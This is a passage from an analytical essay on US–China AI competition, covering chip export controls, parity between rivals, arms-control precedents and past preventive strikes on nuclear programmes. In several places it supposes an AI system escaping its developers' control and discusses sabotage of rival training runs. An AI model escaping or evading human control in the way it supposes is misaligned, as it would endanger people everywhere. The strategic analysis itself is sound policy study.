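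Sullivan abandoned it on 16 September 2022, in a speech published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". This aim is still relative but has no upper limit, so it conflicts with any lead threshold China could adopt. He also said that sanctions on Russia had shown how export controls could wear down an adversary's battlefield strength, which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

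In October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above fixed levels of performance. According to *Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the measures were meant to dramatically slow Chinese development, if not freeze it. The limits were set in absolute terms, but a fixed limit produces a growing lead as the best chips improve. The table assumes that the best chip's performance doubles every two years, that each doubling is one generation, and that both rules initially hold the buyer two generations back.

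| Years since the rule began | Best chip on sale to the buyer, sliding scale | Best chip on sale to the buyer, fixed limit | Seller's lead, fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% of the seller's best | 25% of the seller's best | 4 years |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% | 6 years |
| 4 | 25% | about 6% | 8 years |
| 8 | 25% | about 1.6% | 12 years |

These figures leave out chips that the buyer makes or smuggles in. The American limit restricted only the buyers, so it was not a capability threshold in the sense used so far. Republicans in Congress supported the new approach. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued that staying a generation or two ahead of China through innovation would fail unless the United States also denied and delayed China's access to critical technologies.

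China complained to the World Trade Organization and later restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It also spent heavily on its own industry, investing the equivalent of an American CHIPS Act every year, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Sullivan valued that act at $52 billion.

A fixed limit does not easily explain the next changes. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the American rules. The Trump administration halted sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The chip's performance had not changed. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

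In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia was to send the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could still not be sold there. In effect, Washington had gone back to a relative rule under which China could buy an older generation of chips.

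Few of the Nvidia H200 chips reached China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, China approved its first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia.

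China's reluctance to buy American chips is a problem for any leader that hopes to reassure a rival by selling it chips. The United States had just stopped and restarted sales of the H20, and buying American chips would weaken the domestic industry China would need if supplies stopped again. Under a lead threshold, the follower could refuse help, fall further behind and then treat the gap as grounds for an attack. The leader would want both sides to agree that refused chips count toward closing the gap, but the follower has little reason to accept this.

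The US government tightened the rules again in November 2026, after reports that Chinese companies were using American chips in other countries' data centres. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the main change is that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The limit equals about 760 H200s and applies to the combined total for linked data centres. Most exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

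The new limit is fixed, but its purpose is still to preserve a relative lead. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes the wider ban on selling China the most advanced chips as an attempt to keep an edge in the AI rivalry. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) uses "super intelligence" for chips and servers already on the market, so the term does not refer to any level of AI capability.

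The same rule rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export classification for model weights. The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. By contrast, a government applying a capability threshold would be more likely to control the weights of any model above the threshold and worry less about chips that run harmless models.

China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026). Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company would stop selling H200s in China. Two days later, when the rule took effect, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Both spoke of stable relations, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*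 (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

It is unclear how far the controls have widened the real gap. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips ended up in China. Technopolis News says that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. Smuggling and remote access narrow a lead in chips much as theft narrows a lead in models, and they make it harder for Washington to know how large its lead is.

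Someone who fears loss of control or misuse could still defend the chip controls, since they may reduce the number of projects near a dangerous level of capability. But the rules never limited what American companies could build. The Senate committee that questioned Huang on 3 December called its hearing "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington's concern is keeping its lead.

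### Sharing benefits without sharing the technology

A leader could instead share what AI produces, such as medicines, cheaper energy or money, and keep the models and chips to itself. This distinction is useful but not sharp, because a rival can spend the money on chips, and a rival that can use a model over the internet can train its own model on the outputs. Sharing civil nuclear technology created a similar problem. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

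| What A shares | Effect on the lead | Could it bring another project to the capability line? | Can A take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Narrows the lead in models at once | Yes, for anyone with enough chips | No |
| Chips | Narrows the lead in computing power | Yes, for the buyer | Only by ending future sales |
| Access over the internet | Narrows it slowly, if B copies the model's answers | Possibly | Yes, except for what B has learned |
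| Medicines, energy or money | Narrows it little, unless B spends the gains on AI | Only indirectly | Only by ending future payments |

In the two-period example, attacking is worth 1.2 to B, and waiting is worth at most 1.1 if B's chance of winning a war will fall to 0.1. If A gives B benefits worth an extra 0.1 before the shift in power, B has no reason to attack. A promise of benefits afterwards doesn't help, because of the commitment problem. If the second period is worth five times as much, attacking is worth 3.6 and waiting only 1.5, so A would have to give B 2.1 in advance, which is more than twice the whole prize in the first period. Benefits can compensate B for a modest or temporary loss of power, but they are unlikely to compensate it for permanent domination.

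Hendrycks and colleagues see the same weakness when they discuss sharing AI's wealth within a country. A government that hands out money can later withhold it, so they suggest giving each citizen a key to some computing power that only that citizen could use or rent out. They also mention joint off-switches as a way to make MAIM more stable. If A's chips needed regular approval from both governments to keep running, B could stop a dangerous project without having an equally dangerous one of its own. This could address both of B's fears. But A might secretly build chips without the lock, and B might threaten to switch off A's hospitals and banks in an unrelated dispute.

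Sharing benefits does not by itself make a dangerous project safer, but it can make both states more willing to stay below the capability line. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a later stage, after relations have improved, in which several countries jointly supervise a slow recursion and negotiate how to share its benefits. A promise to share is easier to believe while both states are still below the line, because if A breaks it, B can sabotage A's project or resume its own.

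## Deciding whether to accept a near-equal rival

If A shares enough, or B works fast enough, the two states end up with AI of nearly the same quality. This is the goal under a lead threshold, but under a capability threshold each state whose AI exceeds the threshold is a separate danger.

The main argument for parity is that neither state can dictate to the other. In the two-period example, B has no reason to attack if it expects to keep level with A, because its chance of winning a war would then stay the same.

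Even while B is behind, it has less reason to attack if it expects to catch up, because it then fears only a temporary loss of power. But Burdette and Demelash warn that the same expectation gives the leader a reason to strike while it is still ahead.

Parity also lets each state keep a check on the other. B could use its own AI to look for weaknesses in A's defences and to test A's claims about safety. If a system escaped from A's laboratories, B might be able to defend itself with one that was nearly as capable.

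*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues) goes furthest in accepting near-equal rivals. In its scenario, humanity makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". It also delays superintelligence until 2040. Without that delay, dozens of projects could cross a capability threshold.

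### How near-equality can go wrong

Whether a small gap stays small depends on how much AI progress speeds up further progress. Suppose B's AI is 95% as capable as A's and both improve in the same way. B stays at 95% of A's level if each doubling of capability takes as long as the last, but falls far behind if each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| A's capability (now = 1) | B's capability if doublings take equal time | B's capability if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
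|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 95 | 16 |

If A's first doubling takes a year, the right-hand column covers about two years, and B is 38 days behind throughout. A's progress can't speed up forever. If a shortage of chips stopped A at 100, A would be about six times as capable as B at that point, but B would catch up 38 days later.

B then has to consider what A could do in those weeks. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that there is almost always a lag between an idea for a weapon and its use, which makes a short lead hard to exploit on the battlefield. This argument gives B less reassurance about cyberattacks, which don't need factories.

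Near-equality also leaves little time for caution. A state that is eight months ahead can spend that time on safety tests and still finish first, but a one-week lead allows only a week of tests. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of racing teams, when the teams know each other's abilities, the leader can take more care the further ahead it is, and an exact tie leaves no room for care. The model also shows that teams can become less careful when they know more about each other's abilities. A large lead makes caution possible, but the leader may use it to go faster instead.

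Two hurried projects also create two chances of losing control. Suppose a lone leader would be careful enough to cut its risk to 10%, while two equal rivals would each run the 20% risk of the earlier example. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one rival loses control is 36%. Suppose also that a lone A that kept control of its AI would dominate B half the time. B should then prefer parity only if it considers domination at least 58% as bad as the disaster. If both projects used the same flawed methods and would fail together, parity would carry a risk of only 20%, and that threshold would drop to 22%. American and Chinese companies use similar methods, so the actual threshold is probably between the two.

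### Whether equal powers fight less

Long before AI, scholars of international relations disagreed about whether equal power prevents war. In the balance-of-power tradition, states attack when they expect an easy win, so equality deters both sides. A. F. K. Organski instead argued in *World Politics* (1958) that war was most likely when a dissatisfied challenger drew level with the dominant power, because a much weaker state would not dare to attack and a much stronger one would not need to.

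The statistical evidence is mixed. In *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972), Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that an even spread of power was associated with less war among the major powers in the nineteenth century, but with more war in the twentieth. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) examined pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger.

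*The War Ledger* (1980), by Organski and Jacek Kugler, separates equality from overtaking in its study of the leading rivals since 1860. It found no wars in the four cases where one rival was clearly stronger, and none in the six where the two were equal but neither was overtaking the other. Five of the ten cases where one was overtaking the other ended in war. Twenty cases are very few, and the wars in them come from a handful of conflicts, all fought before any such pair of rivals both had nuclear weapons.

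If the pattern holds for AI, B should worry less about parity than about one state overtaking the other. AI rivals can change places with each new model, so two nearly equal states may overtake each other often. Overtaking would not trigger a lead threshold, because the gap is smallest at that moment.

Robert Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) suggests why both schools could find support. In his model, war is least likely when the division of territory and other benefits matches the division of power. Equal power therefore keeps the peace if the existing settlement is also roughly equal. If the settlement reflects one state's past dominance, a newly equal rival has a reason to demand changes. If China drew level with the United States in AI, it might well want changes to American alliances in the Pacific.

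### Treaties with fixed ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 legally fixed the ratios between the great powers' battle fleets. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3.

Japan had asked for 70% of the American total rather than 60%. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet to win. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70% and 1.67 times at 60%. American codebreakers read Tokyo's telegrams and learned that Japan would settle for 60%, so the American delegation insisted on that figure. Japan accepted 60%, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific.

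The Washington treaty ended a costly race in battleships, but it capped the size of individual cruisers without limiting their number, so the navies competed in cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruiser fleets of the three largest navies. Japan then demanded full equality, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and left the follow-up talks in January 1936. The limits lapsed at the end of that year. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which far exceeded the old limit of 35,000 tons per ship.

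The United States and the Soviet Union had similar trouble deciding what to count. Their 1972 interim agreement froze missile launchers at unequal levels, with 1,054 on land for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept this because it had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile, and the agreement counted neither bombers nor warheads. Congress still insisted on equal numbers in any later treaty. SALT II, signed in 1979, therefore limited each side to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250.

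The US Senate never approved SALT II, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any chance of a vote. Both governments still kept roughly to its limits until the United States exceeded them in 1986, but each added thousands of warheads in that time. The START treaty of 1991 cut the numbers to 6,000 warheads each under its counting rules, and New START (2010) cut them to 1,550. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

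In both cases the rivals shifted their efforts to whatever the treaties did not restrict. A treaty that equalised AI chips would presumably shift the competition to algorithms, which are much harder to count than battleships. Both sets of treaties set ceilings as well as ratios, so they are poor evidence for a rule that limits only the gap between rivals, which would allow two equal navies to both double in size.

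Japan's experience is a warning about unequal ratios. The treaty required Japan to accept permanent inferiority to two powers it might have to fight, and its navy came to regard the ratio as a humiliation. An AI agreement that fixed today's American lead would require the same of China.

### Resilience instead of threats

Peace between the Cold War superpowers depended less on equal numbers of weapons than on each side's ability to strike back after any attack. Michael Mazarr bases his alternative to MAIM on this idea in his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published in February 2026. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making a first strike the normal response. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements.

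The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work, but thinks the promises would provide a basis for further agreements. The governments could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and the United States could show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities.

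Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about AI projects in China and elsewhere. American intelligence would need to spot misuse and loss of control, trace attacks to their source, and notice which abilities are advancing fastest. He expects this work to eventually matter more than reporting on rival armed forces.

The United States would keep investing in AI models and in the use of AI across society so that it never fell decisively behind.

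Resilience is the main part of this strategy. Developers would disperse, conceal and harden their facilities, defend them against physical and digital attack, and keep spare capacity. The country as a whole would protect its infrastructure, improve its cybersecurity and prepare to operate with damaged systems. Researchers would work on keeping AI under control. Any attacker should expect the United States to survive and retaliate.

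Mazarr's case depends on his doubt that there will be a single decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive at different times in different fields, with a growing series of accidents and attacks by small groups. When he wrote, he saw little sign that either government expected such a moment, but he accepts that a single profound threshold could change their minds. Since then, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has risen steeply, which is a reason not to rely on gradual progress, though it doesn't prove that a sudden threshold is coming.

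The elements are also in some tension with one another. If both countries conceal and disperse their data centres, neither can easily monitor the other's progress. "Staying even" sets a minimum position for the United States but doesn't limit its lead, although Mazarr says that equivalence would reassure both sides. And a government that promises not to attack gives up force as a last resort if its rival begins a dangerous recursion. The promise is worth making for someone who fears war more than loss of control. Someone who fears loss of control more would want an exception for a project that crosses a capability line, but that would bring back much of the uncertainty the promise was supposed to remove.

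Frelinger and Mueller set out RAND's AGI Rideout strategy two months later. Like Mazarr's approach, it emphasizes resilience, but it depends less on parity. It would protect the AI industry and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. Mazarr wants the United States to stay level with China and exchange promises with it. A state that could ride out its rival's success would need neither parity nor promises, so it could let the rival gain a very large lead before taking preventive action, or set no lead threshold at all. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) also makes resilience and risk management central to competing in AI.

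Neither Resilient Equilibrium nor AGI Rideout would stop a dangerous project, so neither does much for someone whose main fear is loss of control.

### Getting ahead and promising restraint

Parity may fail even if everyone wants it, so a state that gets ahead needs another way to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. Such restraint would preserve the lead but change how others expect the leader to use it.

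One approach is to send costly signals, which are actions that a state secretly planning aggression would not find worthwhile. Patell and Guest sort these by when the leader bears the cost.

| Signal | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise, with a loss of reputation for breaking it | Only if breaking the promise costs more than domination is worth |
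| Sunk cost | Spending money now to show good intentions | No, because the money is gone whatever the leader does later |
| Instalment cost | Paying to maintain a commitment for years | No, because the leader pays whether or not it attacks |
| Reducible cost | A deposit that the leader recovers by behaving well | Only if the deposit is worth more than domination |

Sunk and instalment costs fail to show that a leader is peaceful, because an aggressive leader will accept costs at least as high to look peaceful. It gains more than a peaceful leader from avoiding a preventive war, since it plans to use the time to dominate everyone.

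A large shift in power weakens the other two signals as well. A leader with overwhelming AI might care little about its reputation, and a deposit that is enormous today could be trivial after years of AI-driven growth. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked. But a dominant United States might seize the chips, so the country holding them would have to destroy them as soon as an attack began.

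Intentions can also change. A peaceful president may have an aggressive successor, and power may change the views of whoever holds it. In Patell and Guest's model, B holds back only if the probability that A turns aggressive is no greater than B's loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If B would lose 1 from war and 10 from domination, it attacks when that probability is above 10%.

Removing the ability to attack would be a stronger guarantee than a signal. The United States might build AI that could not design devastating weapons or, as Delaney suggests, AI that refused to help attack another country. It might also build weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace.

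Patell and Guest find several problems with these guarantees. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. A rival would have to verify the behaviour of every known system and rule out secret ones. AI that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same restrictions. The shift in power matters here too, though less directly than for signals, because more capable AI gives its owner more ways around a guarantee written for earlier technology.

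The prospects of avoiding war are better if rivals are unsure how much they have to fear. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then gain one, and a 50% chance that it would use the advantage to destroy the Chinese state. The combined probability is 12.5%, just above the 10% at which B attacks. Reassurance that lowered Beijing's estimate of the last of these three chances below 40% would be enough to prevent war. Patell and Guest add that restraint need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

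If restraint became fully credible, the case for a lead threshold would be much weaker, because a large lead would no longer threaten anyone's survival. B might still fear losing a dispute over trade or territory, so partly credible restraint would be a reason to raise the limit on the lead rather than abolish it. The case for a capability threshold would hardly change, because American promises would not bind an AI system that escaped American control or stop terrorists from misusing AI.

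Restraint also has an advantage over parity for someone who fears both domination and disaster, because it doesn't require a second project at the same dangerous level. Patell and Guest don't settle whether restraint is a better strategy than preserving a balance. At present, parity is easier for B to believe in, because B can see some of its own strength but has to take A's future intentions on trust.

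### States outside the leading pair

Parity between the United States and China does not help a country far behind both. If Russia adopted a lead threshold of 12 months, both countries would probably exceed it already. Sabotaging one would leave the other ahead, and delaying both by a year might not be enough for Russia to catch up.

Nuclear weapons give Russia another form of protection. Fearon points out that North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. He compares a conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and says a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A nuclear-armed state without AGI could therefore resist demands on its vital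 interests.

Fearon thinks the first states to exploit AI on the battlefield might be able to seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power. Russia might also respond to a growing gap by building stranger weapons. Fearon links its Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo, to Russian worries about American missile defence and to the American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited such defences. He suggests that states afraid of AI-enabled defences could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into a rival's cities. So even if the two leading states were at parity, a nuclear stand-off elsewhere could become much more dangerous.

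Agreements between the leaders may make outsiders more suspicious. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would set standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. This could make the leaders' projects easier to watch, but Russia would have no reason to assume that the members would protect its interests. A promise between Washington and Beijing not to attack each other's data centres would not bind Moscow either.

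A third country can also upset parity between the two leaders. China never joined the Soviet–American limits on nuclear weapons, and as its arsenal grew, American officials became less willing to accept equality with Russia alone. A third country with a fast-improving AI project could similarly make the leaders less willing to accept equality under an AI agreement.

A capability threshold is more useful than one based on relative lead to a state in Russia's position, because an escaped AI system would threaten Russia no matter how far Russia trailed the leaders. Russia could demand that both leaders stay below the threshold and accept inspection, without having to catch up with either. Most countries have neither leading AI nor nuclear weapons, so they would depend on allies or on limits that the leaders accepted for themselves.

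## Checking the choice against past preventive action

Since the 1940s, the United States, Israel and several other countries have had to decide whether to stop rivals from building nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen strikes since 1941 on nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons, and describes others that governments planned but abandoned. His survey ends before the recent attacks on Iran. Few of these governments announced a threshold in advance, so anyone looking for one has to infer it from what officials said and did.

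### A closing lead: the Soviet Union, 1945–1950

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and few expected that to last. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) describes how the shifting nuclear balance of the early Cold War worried American officials, some of whom wanted to use their advantage before it disappeared. According to the military historian Gian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced planning, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first.

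Some of the proposals set a capability threshold. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would let only close and trusted allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's means of making them before that country became a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, as another supporter of preventive strikes, but Russell mainly wanted to threaten war so that Moscow would accept international control of atomic energy.

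The United States greatly overestimated how long it had before the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. In July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month.

The American lead was not decisive either. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could probably have overrun Western Europe. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech proposing to start a war to compel peace, and the government disowned it. NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of that year, rejected preventive war for both military and moral reasons.

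This case shows that a state can let a huge lead close without fighting, but it is a poor test of a lead threshold. Such a threshold would have given the Soviet Union, which was behind, a reason to attack. Moscow had no good way to strike American laboratories, so it stole secrets from them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave its agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

### A fixed line: China, 1963–1964

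By the early 1960s, the United States had to decide whether to stop China, a much weaker country, from reaching a fixed threshold, its first nuclear test. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy saw a Chinese test as probably "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s".

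The United States had nearly 30,000 warheads by 1964, so nobody feared that China would soon overtake it. Officials did worry about relative influence in Asia, because they expected China's neighbours to move closer to Beijing. They also worried about how many countries would have the bomb, since India and others might build their own.

Kennedy mused that an anonymous plane could destroy China's few nuclear facilities. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options from sabotage by Taiwanese forces to a tactical nuclear weapon, but thought overt force unrealistic without Soviet help. A later plan for conventional bombing needed so many flights that the chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack. Kennedy sent an envoy to ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China or let the United States do so, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

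Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then wrote the first detailed analyses of what a Chinese bomb would mean and what an attack could achieve. He concluded that the bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. An attack might miss sites that the CIA hadn't found. It would set China back perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground. Johnson thought other countries might accept an attack if China openly flouted worldwide arms control agreements, but no such agreements existed yet, and France was unlikely to sign them.

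American intelligence was poor throughout. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, so a sabotage team sent there to stop the bomb would have attacked the wrong plant. They thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was unfinished, although it had been producing bomb material since January 1964. In August 1964, the CIA predicted that China would not test a bomb before 1965.

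On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's top advisers decided it would be better to let China's nuclear test happen than to take unprovoked military action alone, and he agreed. They also approved one more approach to Moscow, which failed. China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October.

Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good. After testing a bomb, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and did not become more aggressive, and President Nixon visited Beijing within eight years. But the fear of proliferation was partly right, because China's test strengthened the case for an Indian bomb, and India's test in 1974 spurred Pakistan's weapons program.

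The United States never applied its line evenly. France had tested a bomb in 1960, and nobody proposed bombing French laboratories. In 1961, the State Department's planning director suggested helping India test a bomb before China did, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused. After the Chinese test, a presidential committee considered and rejected a more even-handed policy, which combined possible force against China with a blockade of France's Pacific test sites and an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

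### Bombing a reactor: Iraq and Syria

Israel has been more willing to act. In June 1981, its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq could start it up. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. Begin announced that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy now known as the Begin Doctrine. The doctrine sets a capability threshold only for enemies, and Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s.

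Israel timed its strike on Iraq's reactor according to how long a strike would remain possible. Bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so Israel attacked before Iraq loaded the fuel, years before Iraq could have had a bomb.

Scholars still dispute whether the raid worked. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Although the programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

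*The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, takes the opposing view and argues that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes fell behind by much longer than technical delays alone would have caused. They eventually did, but Iraq failed to get a bomb largely because it invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost the war that followed and had to admit inspectors, none of which Israel could have counted on in 1981. The secret programme was also harder to attack. Fuhrmann notes that some Iraqi facilities escaped the bombing in 1991 partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

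Syria is a better case for the Begin Doctrine than Iraq. In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to attack it, fearing "severe blowback" from a strike without warning or announced justification. Israel kept quiet about the raid for years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site, and no large secret programme is known to have followed. Syria depended on foreign help and soon collapsed into civil war, so it was less able than Iraq to start again.

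The two raids succeeded in destroying their targets because each country had a single vital facility and was still far from a bomb. An attack this early is also hard to justify, because the danger is still mostly a forecast. According to INSS, Israel's enemies have since made their programmes harder to attack.

### Disputed lines: Iran

Iran's programme was large and spread over several sites, and governments disagreed about which step would go too far. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share. The table shows roughly what share of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is complete at each level, assuming the waste contains 0.3% of the isotope.

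| Enrichment level | Significance | Work completed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Power-reactor fuel, and Iran's limit under the 2015 nuclear deal | 64% |
| 20% | Fuel for some research reactors | 90% |
| 60% | Iran's highest declared production level, from 2021 | 98% |
| 90% | Weapons grade | 100% |

A red line at 90% enrichment, which is weapons grade, would give almost no warning. In 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that the line should be set before Iran had enough 20% enriched uranium to make a bomb with further enrichment. Iran kept its stock below that amount by converting some of it into a form that was harder to enrich further. Meanwhile, it installed better centrifuges, which would let it reach weapons grade faster if it later tried to.

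The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers limited Iran's nuclear program so that it would need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually broke the limits. By 2025, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could make that much uranium in probably less than a week, though building a usable weapon would have taken longer. In March of that year, they also judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

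Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear program but did not end it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. In April 2021, an explosion at the Natanz enrichment site, for which Iran blamed Israel, cut power to the centrifuges. Within days, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. Sabotaging an AI training run could similarly provoke the state developing the AI to push its program further.

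Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Netanyahu argued that Iran could build a weapon within months. His threshold for attacking was therefore how close Iran was to a bomb, while the Trump administration had been demanding in negotiations that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. The United States and Israel began another air campaign at the end of February 2026.

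The attacks badly damaged Iran's nuclear plants, but its enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. In June 2026, after three months of war, inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had made no major changes to their assessment of Iran's programme, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reports that the agency had no information on the enriched uranium and could not carry out its safeguards duties. In August, experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) said that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60% to make up to ten bombs after further processing.

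Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports the most recent assessment, from late October, in which IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council there was no evidence of repairs at the damaged sites. Grossi again asked for access because he was concerned about Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which was measured at 440.9 kg just before the first attacks. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA assumes a bomb needs 25 kg, so the stockpile is estimated to be enough for ten bombs.

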